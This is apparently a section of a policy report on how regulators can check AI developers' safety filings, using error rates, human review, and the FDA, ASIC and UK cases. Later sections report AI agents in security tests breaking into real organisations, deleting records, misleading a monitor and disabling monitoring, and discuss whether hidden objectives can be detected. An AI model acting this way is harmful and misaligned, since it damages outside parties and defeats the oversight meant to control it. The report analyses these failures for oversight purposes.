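So the auditor has nearly an even chance of finding nothing and concluding that the model missed nothing. The sample would have to include 176 of the 335 answers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the four. With so few documents, it makes more sense for a person to read the quotation behind every "yes". Reading all 335 would take about 17 hours at three minutes each. Sampling is better suited to large volumes, such as incident reports from the public, and to noticing when a tool starts to fail often.

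### Planted errors and second readers

In practice, a regulator has to measure the 90% and 8% that this example assumes, and the most direct way is to plant errors.

Staff start with documents in which two people agree that the elements are present. In some copies they delete the passage that contains one element. In others they replace it with a sentence that has no substance, change a date so that it conflicts with another document, or soften "will" to "aims to". Each copy should have only one planted error, because models in the missing-lines experiment did worse when less was missing. Staff leave some copies unaltered to measure false alarms. The model then reviews all the copies using the usual questions, and staff compare its answers with their list of planted errors.

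A test with 30 planted gaps gives only a rough estimate of how often the model catches gaps. If it catches 27, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 73% and 98%. On the 400 checks, that would mean between one and 11 missed gaps. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between two and seven missed gaps. Planting 100 gaps takes a few days, and the regulator can reuse them to compare models.

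Planted errors shouldn't be the only test for long. Magesh and colleagues warn that a vendor can fix the particular errors a test exposes without solving the underlying problem. Staff also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

A second reader can find the other errors by answering the same questions without seeing the model's answers. The Stanford team did something similar when it had a fourth person grade 48 answers without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades matched 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. In the unemployment insurance study, the government's lawyers and STARA each found provisions that the other had missed, which is the best evidence that a person and a model work well together.

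Two independent readers also allow an estimate of what both missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the model finds 36 real gaps and the person finds 30, of which 27 are also on the model's list:

estimated total = 36 × 30 ÷ 27 = 40

Together they have found 39 different gaps, so about one remains. This estimate is too low if some gaps are hard for everyone to see, and using two similar language models as the readers would make it lower still. When the two readers disagree, a third person should decide without knowing which answer came from the model. Otherwise the regulator risks repeating the mistake in the Department of Labor's key, where the official answer was wrong and the tool's was right.

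### When people trust the output too much

All these safeguards depend on people who are willing to disagree with the model. Court cases show that trained professionals sometimes fail to check even when they have a legal duty to do so.

In a New York trademark case, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He filed more false citations after the court questioned the first ones. The judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial, and ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

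A well-known brand can also make people less careful. Vaquill describes *Farris*, a case from April 2026 in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

Public officials make the same mistake. In Mississippi, a law clerk used generative AI on a federal court's temporary order against a state law on diversity teaching. The order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, misquoted the legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. The court called these errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court disagreed in October 2026, set aside the case's preliminary injunction and moved the case to a different judge. A regulator that accused a company on the basis of an invented sentence would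 risk the same outcome, even if the company had broken the law.

These are individual failures that came to light, so they don't show how often people accept a wrong answer. A regulator can measure that among its own staff by planting false findings in the reviewers' queue, such as a finding that quotes a real sentence that doesn't support it. Staff should know that the queue sometimes contains planted findings, but not which ones they are, and a supervisor should remove them before anything goes to a company. If reviewers accept 6 of 20 planted findings, a person's signature on a finding is much weaker evidence than it appears. Requiring reviewers to write their own answer before they see the model's should help.

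### What a person must reread

The more serious the consequence for the company, the more a person should read before the regulator acts.

| Before the regulator... | What people must do |
|---|---|
| asks the company an informal question | One person reads the quoted passage and the page around it. For a missing element, they read the sections where it would belong. |
| sends a formal request or notice | One person reads the whole document and any others that the company treats as part of it, and confirms which version was in force. |
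| finds a breach or seeks a penalty | A second person, who hasn't seen the model's answers, reaches the same conclusion from the documents and the law. A lawyer confirms that the duty applied. |
| announces that it found no problems | One person reads the quotation behind every "yes". |

The last row is easy to overlook because a clean result contains no accusation, but the company will cite that result and the public may rely on it.

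Two further rules apply to every row. If the model drafted any part of a letter or decision, a person should open each source it cites. If a quotation is wrong, the reviewer should redo the finding from the start instead of deleting the quotation and keeping the conclusion. According to Vaquill, an Oregon court treated a lawyer's removal of fake cases from a brief as a cover-up because the brief still made the legal claims those cases had supported.

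One person could do the minimum rechecking for the ten system cards in about a working week. Reading 335 quotations takes 17 hours, and 65 flags at 20 minutes each take another 22. Reading all ten cards in full, at 150 pages each, would take 75 hours. The model therefore saves about half the time, or less if several flags lead to formal action.

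## What happened when regulators used generative AI on submissions

Planted errors and second readers are still rare in practice. Several public bodies have used generative AI on documents sent to them by companies or the public, but few have measured its errors and fewer have published the results. The most closely watched case is in drug regulation, where companies file confidential evidence about their own products, as they do in AI regulation.

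### Elsa at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for all its staff on 2 June 2025. At the launch, the FDA said Elsa could, for example, summarise adverse events (harm that patients may have suffered from a drug), compare drug labels and write code for databases. Staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to choose which sites to inspect first.

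Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, first ran in Amazon's GovCloud, a service for sensitive government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). The FDA stated that the models did not train on data submitted by companies and that all information stayed within the agency. Confidential filings need these protections, but the announcement cited no outside audit to confirm them.

The FDA's claims about time savings are also hard to check. When it announced its pilot results in May 2025, it quoted an official who said review tasks that used to take three days now took minutes, but it didn't explain whether that included the time spent checking the output. A year later, FDA officials told a legal conference that staff had been spending about half their time gathering information for reviews. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) relays their claim that AI was dramatically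 reducing this, but gives no figure for the time saved.

*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported two days after Elsa's launch that some staff found it accurate and helpful while others got wrong answers. Later that month, FDA officials told an industry meeting that they had taken critical steps to ensure Elsa did not hallucinate (*FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever*, Regulatory Focus, 2025).

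In July, CNN reported that Elsa hallucinated (summarised in Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). CNN spoke to six current and former employees. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes, and three said it invented studies. One told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable."

The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that the FDA's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and compared Elsa to other large language models. The commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had "not heard those specific concerns" and that using Elsa was voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

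Interviews with six people can show that Elsa invented studies, but not how often. Some coverage also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Medical Economics attributes the remark about double-checking to a reviewer who spoke to BioSpace, but other outlets attribute almost the same words to CNN's source, so this is probably a single complaint.

Limited access to documents may have been one cause. NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025), which carried a CNN report, notes that Elsa couldn't access many of the documents reviewers needed. A language model can generate a plausible description of a study it can't access.

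Errors are also easier to catch in some tasks than in others. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that Makary had promised Elsa would revolutionise approvals, but later told CNN that most staff used it to organise information, including finding studies and summarising meetings. Someone who attended a meeting can spot a bad summary of it from memory, but a reviewer has to search for a study to discover that it was invented.

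### Elsa in 2026

In May 2026 the FDA (2026) released Elsa 4.0. The agency also combined more than 40 sources of application and submission data into one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. Staff had previously uploaded documents into each chat. The new version can search the web, convert scanned pages into searchable text and run custom agents. It runs on Google's cloud, and the FDA repeated its promise about training.

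Connecting Elsa to the FDA's own records should help with the missing documents, but Skadden raises the question of firewalls between companies. If one assistant can search every company's submissions, a reviewer working on one drug could receive an answer based on a competitor's confidential file. An AI regulator that put all developers' filings into one searchable system would need to limit each search to the files the reviewer is allowed to see.

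The FDA also states that its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs. This is a good safeguard only if staff have time for it, and the employee who complained to CNN was worried about answers that nobody had time to check.

Officials also claimed 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction, which removes companies' confidential information from documents before the FDA releases them. Skadden doesn't explain what the 98% measures. If it is the share of words classified correctly, a program that redacted nothing could score highly, so the share of confidential passages missed would be more informative.

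The FDA doesn't seem to have published an error rate for any version of Elsa. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

Skadden now advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing them. Companies adapted similarly to machine readers of financial reports, and frontier developers would have the same incentive.

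### The Australian trial

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, tested a language model before deciding whether to use one. Amazon Web Services ran the trial in January and February 2024. Meta's Llama2-70B and ASIC staff summarised the same sample of public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms.

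Five ASIC employees then scored both sets of summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) gives the totals, and Wright's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (2024) gives three of the scores that make up those totals.

| What the assessors scored | People | Llama 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 12 | 10 | 15 |
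| Finding mentions of ASIC, with brief context | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Finding recommendations on conflicts of interest | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 26 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 61 (81%) | 35 (47%) | 75 |

The model came closest to people on coherence and did worst on finding mentions of ASIC, where people got full marks. A model's summary can therefore read almost as well as a person's while leaving out what the reader needs, so a regulator shouldn't judge a tool by how well it writes.

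interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* quotes the assessors' comments on particular errors. The model missed much of one submission's commentary on ASIC, including a passage under the heading "corporate regulator". It took recommendations from an attachment and presented them as the submission's own. For another submission, the human summary simply recorded that there were no references to ASIC, while the model added analysis that wasn't in the document. All three errors could also occur in a review of safety frameworks.

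ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the AI summaries were "bland" but not misleading, although Amazon's draft report found misleading information in some of them. The assessors generally agreed that the output could create more work because staff would have to check it against the original submissions.

These scores don't show how well current models would do. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and could take in only about 4,000 tokens at a time, or roughly six pages, so a long submission wouldn't have fitted. Several current models can take in more than 200 times as much. The testers had only one week to improve the model and its prompts, and Amazon noted that other promising models came out during the trial. The test was also small, with five assessors and one kind of document, and three of the assessors said afterwards they had suspected AI was involved.

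The design of ASIC's trial is more useful today than its result. ASIC compared the model with its own staff on a real task, hid which summaries came from the model, and scored them on specific things a regulator would want to find. A regulator could repeat the trial with a current model in a few weeks.

ASIC shelved the tool right after the pilot, according to FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*. But Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Financial Services* quotes an ASIC commissioner who said in April 2025 that the agency was exploring AI to assess the large number of misconduct reports it receives. This task is much like sorting the public's reports of AI incidents.

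ASIC's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, updated in February 2026, lists compliance, fraud detection and enforcement among the regulator's current uses of AI. A person reviews or oversees every use before ASIC acts on the output. ASIC also keeps an internal register that names someone accountable for each use. APRA, the prudential regulator that supervises Australia's banks and insurers, is more cautious. It limits its use of AI to internal efficiency and has not deployed any AI that makes decisions about the companies it supervises without human intervention.

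### Consult, the UK's tool for public consultations

The UK government has published more about the errors of a tool called Consult. It analyses public consultation responses, which can number more than 100,000. Consult first groups the responses to a question by common theme, and officials edit the list of themes. A language model then assigns themes from this list to each response, and reviewers correct its choices with tick boxes. According to DSIT's official transparency record, *Consult*, the tool makes no policy decisions.

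*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Consult on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and its average F1 score was 0.76. Two human reviewers had agreed with each other slightly more in an earlier evaluation, choosing identical themes 62% of the time, with an F1 of 0.81.

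But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. They took a median of 23 seconds per response, and some may have accepted a theme they wouldn't have chosen themselves, which would make Consult look better than it is.

Consult's main weakness was missing themes. Reviewers added 1,671 themes it had missed and removed 763 it had wrongly assigned. They also used the label "Other", meaning a reason that no theme covered, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to mark negative comments, and many of the themes missing from Consult's list had been on a longer list that it had condensed. Still, Consult was poor at flagging that its list was incomplete.

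A checklist review of safety frameworks has the same weakness. A model that checks for forty elements may not report an alarming admission on page 90 if none of the elements covers it, which is another reason for a person to read each document.

Makinson and colleagues argue that these errors had little effect on the order of the themes, which matters most for policy. That is mostly right, but on one question the reviewers' corrections changed which theme came first. Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B was first with 329 and A had 250. The same three themes were still at the top, but a minister relying on Consult's ranking would have been wrong about which one people mentioned most.

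A later, larger test covered more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups on almost 83% of responses, while the groups agreed with each other on 55%. This comparison favours Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one particular group.

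The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports a fairer figure, that reviewers left 64–69% of Consult's answers unchanged. If those are the two groups' separate results, Consult matched both groups on about 50% of responses (64 + 69 − 83, where 83 is the percentage on which it matched at least one group). On about 5%, the two groups agreed with each other but not with Consult, and these are the most likely to be real errors. Consult's F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 are also higher than the 0.74 between the two groups, though reviewers again started from its suggestions.

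Processing the 50,000 water responses took about two hours and cost £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they must have checked only a sample. At the Scottish pace, 22 hours would cover about 3,400 responses. The team also read the responses from stakeholders in detail. Sampling makes sense for counting opinions, since a few hundred errors would barely change the totals.

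The 22 hours of checking would cost roughly £800, more than three times the cost of running the software, based on the government's valuation of 75,000 days of manual analysis at £20 million, or about £267 a day. That is still far cheaper than having people read everything. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that, after the Scottish test, the government tried Consult on several other consultations to inform a wider roll-out.

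The same government stopped developing Redbox, a general assistant that helped officials summarise documents and draft briefings. At its peak 5,330 officials used it, but commercial products had begun to offer the same functions. A regulator should therefore be wary of building its own general assistant, and instead spend the money on checklists and test documents, which it can use with any model.

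### What separated the useful tools from the poor ones

| | Elsa | ASIC's trial | Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Almost any reading or writing at the agency | Summaries of submissions, with set things to find | Assigning themes from a fixed list |
| Comparison with people | None published | Scored against staff summaries, without labels | Reviewers' corrections; two expert groups in the water test |
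| Published errors | Only through staff who spoke to reporters | Yes, after a senator asked for the report | Yes, including weaknesses |
| How staff report errors | No public account of one | Assessors' comments | The software records every correction |
| Outcome | In use and expanding | Shelved | In use and expanding |

Elsa also expanded, as the table's last row shows, so a tool can spread without good evidence that it works. The published tests made it possible to tell whether a tool worked. ASIC got a poor result and stopped within weeks. The Consult team learned which themes caused most of the corrections and could try to fix them.

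The task was narrow enough to measure an error rate, because an official can mark a theme as right or wrong in seconds. "Help with scientific review" has no single output to mark, so the FDA would need to split Elsa's work into separate tasks and test each one. For safety frameworks, a checklist of elements already splits the review into separate tasks.

A way to report errors matters most after the launch. The FDA may have an internal channel for complaints about Elsa, but the commissioner hadn't heard about the studies Elsa invented, even though his staff were describing them to journalists. An AI regulator could put a button beside each answer to record the error, the document and the model version, and have someone review the reports every week.

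Three cases are too few to prove that these features cause success, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. Labelling a response with the wrong theme changes one count by one, while an invented study could mislead a decision about a drug. Reviewing a safety framework is closer to the FDA's work, because a single wrong finding can matter. The organisations that ran the tests also had an interest in the results. The Incubator for AI evaluated its own product, and Amazon sells the computing services that such tools run on.

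### Whether AI regulators use these tools

It isn't clear whether the AI Office, Cal OES or California's Attorney General use language models to read developers' filings. The accounts of their work described in earlier sections don't mention it, but that is weak evidence that these offices don't use them. ASIC says in its transparency statement that it may not disclose AI used in surveillance and enforcement, and other agencies could have similar reasons not to disclose theirs. A developer that receives a question from one of these offices may therefore not know whether a person or a program found the relevant passage.

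## What documents alone cannot show

A person or program reading a filing learns only what the developer knew and chose to write down. That is enough to check some safety claims, but checking others requires a second source or someone who can test the model, search its logs, question the staff or visit the building.

### What it takes to check a claim

| What settles the claim | Examples | Who can check it |
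|---|---|---|
| The text itself | The framework defines a threshold for cyberattacks; the company promised outside testing; two pages give the same date for a test | Anyone with the document, including a language model |
| Another record | The company published the card by the release date; an outside evaluator got the result that the card quotes | Anyone who can find the other source, or a regulator that can demand it |
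| Access to the model, logs, staff or premises | The safeguards on an unreleased model work; someone monitored the tests; employees can't copy the model's weights | An inspector, auditor or evaluator whom the company lets in or the law sends in |

A single sentence can contain claims that need different kinds of evidence. Suppose a system card says, "We run all our hacking tests in isolated environments and monitor them continuously." The text is enough to establish that the company made this claim and that it covers every test. Another record could disprove the claim, for example if a victim traced an attack to one of the test computers. Proving it would take the network settings and the monitoring logs. A checklist question about whether the card describes how the company contains its tests would get a "yes" whether or not the claim was true.

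The word "monitor" may also mean less than a reader assumes. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

A claim can move from one row to another when a model is released. Anyone with an account can try to get past a released model's safeguards, but before release only the developer and the people it gives access to can try. The reviewer should therefore record what would settle each claim and update the entry at release. A language model can propose the entry, but a person should check every claim it marks as settled by the text, because it would be a serious mistake to treat a company's description of a safeguard as evidence that the safeguard works.

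### Break-ins that Anthropic had not noticed

A developer can also leave something out because it doesn't know about it. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, the search had found three incidents, in six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

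The test environments had a live internet connection, although Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built them, believed they had none. In each test, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. One fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. In another test, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The first two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

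So for about three months nobody could have reported the April break-in, however honest they were. A card written in that period could have described the tests as isolated, passed every item on the checklist, and contradicted no other published record. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements might well have protected the company. Good faith would be easy to show, but whether the belief was reasonable is more debatable, since Anthropic itself writes that checking the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped.

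A regulator with access to the logs would also have needed to know what to look for. There were six such runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 had only about a 4% chance of including one. A targeted search was much more likely to find one, and language models are well suited to that job. Anthropic used a language model for its first search.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that that search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which it found in August while assembling records for METR. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

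Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search missed no others. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search. A model reading other models' records can also be misled. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the malicious package because the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated led the monitor to accept this as true.

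A reviewer who compared the July post with the later assessment would find that the number of reported incidents rose from three to four and the date of the earliest moved from April to January. The later assessment also reports that one model deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July post doesn't mention.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed most. In July, it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. It now attributes them partly to the models' bias towards evidence that justified carrying on and their willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It concedes that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

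A careful reader could not have learned from the July post that its explanation was wrong. Anthropic found this out by rerunning the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outsider with the complete written record but no access to the model couldn't have run that experiment.

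### The argument that tests can't prove absence

The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues more generally that recent laws and guidelines presume evidence of things that behavioural assurance can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Behavioural assurance here means judging a model by its outputs, mainly through tests and red-teaming.

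Their central step is that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that never had it. If the two records are equally likely, a clean result is no evidence either way. If the concealment is imperfect, the result is some evidence, but possibly not much. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model with one would pass the tests 90% of the time, while a model without one would always pass. After a pass, the probability is

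(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The pass has lowered the estimate from 10% to 9%.

It is much easier to show that something is present than that it is absent. One successful attack on a test network is enough to show that a model can carry out that attack. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability and to set limits on its bias. Their argument covers only claims that hidden objectives and deception are absent.

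They then rank kinds of access to a model on a five-step scale. The lowest step is observing its behaviour, the next is reading documentation, and the higher ones involve its internal workings. The "audit gap" is the distance between the level of access that a law's evidence requires and the level that independent evaluators such as METR and AISI routinely get. Of the seven laws and guidelines in their main comparison, they rate only SB 53 "red", meaning that evaluators can't close the gap with their current access.

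That rating is debatable. SB 53 doesn't require developers to prove that a model has no hidden objectives, so the gap exists only if one reads such a claim into the law. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish what satisfies a law from what an outsider could verify, and they note that a red rating doesn't mean a law is badly drafted. But they also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in an earlier, vetoed bill, although SB 53 has civil penalties of its own. They are right that it dropped that bill's third-party checks.

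The argument doesn't affect most items on a document-review checklist, such as whether a framework names a threshold or a card gives a release date, because these don't depend on what a model might be hiding. It does apply when a reader concludes that a model is honest because its card reports a low rate of deception. It applies more strongly here because the reader has only the developer's summary of the tests, not the test record. For example, Apollo was cautious about its own low figures for Astra, which often wrote that it was being tested.

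Many claims in a framework fall outside both cases because they concern the company rather than the model. An inspector does not need a theory of what goes on inside a model to check who can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts or whether a test computer is connected to the internet. A test of the network could have revealed Anthropic's open connection, for example.

Seth and Sankarapu want claims about the model itself to be backed by evidence from its internal workings. One technique is the linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it runs. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Independent evaluators don't normally get the access this requires. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an evaluator would reproduce the developer's results inside a secure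 computing environment, with the weights sealed. They estimate that this is feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but not for the largest models.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that internal evidence could be as fragile as the tests it supplements. Anthropic's investigation supports this. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5, but its analysis of the model's internal workings only weakly suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. A regulator reading about a probe in a system card would also have to rely on the developer's account, unless someone independent had repeated the measurement.

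### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 tests how far a government can get with a company's written statements. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped, and obstructed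 the state's investigation.

The complaint is brought under two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisances. SB 53 is not in the caption or the introduction, and press accounts of the suit name only the other two. The phrase "failed to comply with its own internal policies" sounds much like SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but several things might explain the law's absence. Cal OES had already taken the view that the break-in didn't have to be reported under SB 53, and OpenAI's internal policies may not be part of its published framework. The older laws also let the state ask for more than a fine. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53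 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it.

Much of the evidence described in the complaint and the press accounts comes from OpenAI's own words.

| Allegation | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI's public statements |
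| It learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later | OpenAI's own account |
| Agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | A report that OpenAI published in October |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | An admission to the Attorney General's office |

A reviewer could have filled in the first three rows from public documents, but the last row took an investigation. Its wording also needs care, because the complaint counts losses of control during testing, while The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the Attorney General's office describing the attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent can escape its controls without attacking anyone, so a reviewer should record the complaint's version and ask OpenAI for the list.

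The state served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. It says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, then about seven weeks after a formal demand the state still had mostly what anyone could read. This may be why the state, conceding how much it doesn't know, describes the known attacks in its complaint as possibly "the tip of the iceberg".

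OpenAI disputes the suit's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has tested the allegations yet.

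Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is widespread. That gives OpenAI a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, which depends on whether they were true. The point may even help the state, because a problem that every lab has identified is harder to call unforeseeable.

### Ways to check what the documents leave out

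| Method | What it can verify | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party compliance review | Whether the company does what its framework promises | Dangers that the framework doesn't cover |
| Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 | Compliance with the law, using unredacted documents | Failures that leave no trace in what the auditor sees |
| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | What one version of a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold | Past incidents, and anything the model does only when it isn't being tested |
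| Whistleblowers | What staff saw, such as a skipped test or an ignored warning | What nobody noticed |
| Independent investigation after an incident | What happened and why, from logs and interviews | Incidents that nobody has found |

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) describes reviews in which an independent outsider assesses whether a company is following its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost more money and create new information security risks, and they note that the reviews might damage the company's reputation. The paper sets out options for who conducts the reviews, what information reviewers use, how they assess compliance, what they disclose, how the findings affect decisions, and when the reviews take place.

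When documents can't settle a claim, what information the reviewer can get matters most. A reviewer who gets only policies and reports is still doing document review, with better access. Being able to pick a date and ask for that day's monitoring alerts, and what staff did about them, lets a reviewer check evidence that policies and reports don't provide. Even then, the review measures the company against its own framework. Anthropic would have passed such a review if its framework promises hacking tests before release but never mentions checking the network.

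Illinois's audit will have more legal weight, because large developers can't decline it. Auditors should ask for logs as well as unredacted documents, since even an unredacted framework only describes what the company intends to do.

The AI Office can test a model itself, which none of the American state laws provides for. Until recently, such testing depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

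Since August, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the Office evaluate a model when a company's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or source code. This would settle a dispute over whether a safeguard works on a particular version, but it wouldn't reveal what an earlier version did in a test in April. For that, the Office would have to request the records. The security question that reporters raised in May also remains, because an attacker might want to steal access to a dangerous model.

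Whistleblowers can report things that no company would put in a filing, at very little cost to the state. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves managing critical safety risks, so a network engineer who noticed an open connection might have to rely on general whistleblower law. Employees can also report only what they know, and nobody at Anthropic knew about its break-ins before July.

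Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes further than most. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR can read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. METR could use this access to check Anthropic's account of the incidents and look for others that the company's searches missed. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic chose the investigator. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, which would take that choice away from the companies.

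### Why the documents still matter

The California case is also a reason to read documents closely, because a later incident can turn a published assurance about testing into evidence that the company misled people. SB 53 and the AI Act also penalise some false statements directly. The public record can be enough to start a case. City & State PA (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which a coalition of attorneys general wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law "based on facts already in the public record".

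Before any incident, a regulator can have a language model go through every framework, model card and blog post and list each assurance about isolation, monitoring, security and testing, with the quotation, the date and the models it covers. When an incident happens, staff can look up what the company had promised by then, and check saved copies if the page has since changed. This work suits a model because it is tedious for people and a missed assurance does little harm, since someone can still search for it later.

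However, liability also gives companies a reason to disclose less, or to replace "constant oversight" with "appropriate oversight". Bonta's complaint, for example, relies partly on a report in which OpenAI disclosed that its own agents could disable monitoring. SB 53 limits how much companies can withhold by requiring them to cover certain subjects, but it doesn't require them to publish research about their own failures. A regulator could reduce the problem by being more lenient about failures that a company discloses voluntarily, while still penalising assurances that the company knew to be false.

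Documents can also help a regulator decide where to send its few inspectors. Suppose six developers have made 200 claims that only an inspection can check, ten of them are false, and the regulator has time to check 20. If it picks at random, it will find one false claim on average. If instead a comparison of the documents flags 40 claims as vague or in conflict with another source, and six of the ten false claims are among them, checking 20 of those at random would find three on average. A gap like the missing loss-of-control tier described in the Midas Project's complaint would put a claim on that list.

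Nothing in the text shows that the other four claims in this example are false, so a regulator that inspected only flagged claims would never check them. It would have missed Anthropic's open internet connection in the same way. The regulator should therefore also inspect a few claims chosen at random, as with the model's "yes" answers, though these inspections would seldom catch a false claim.
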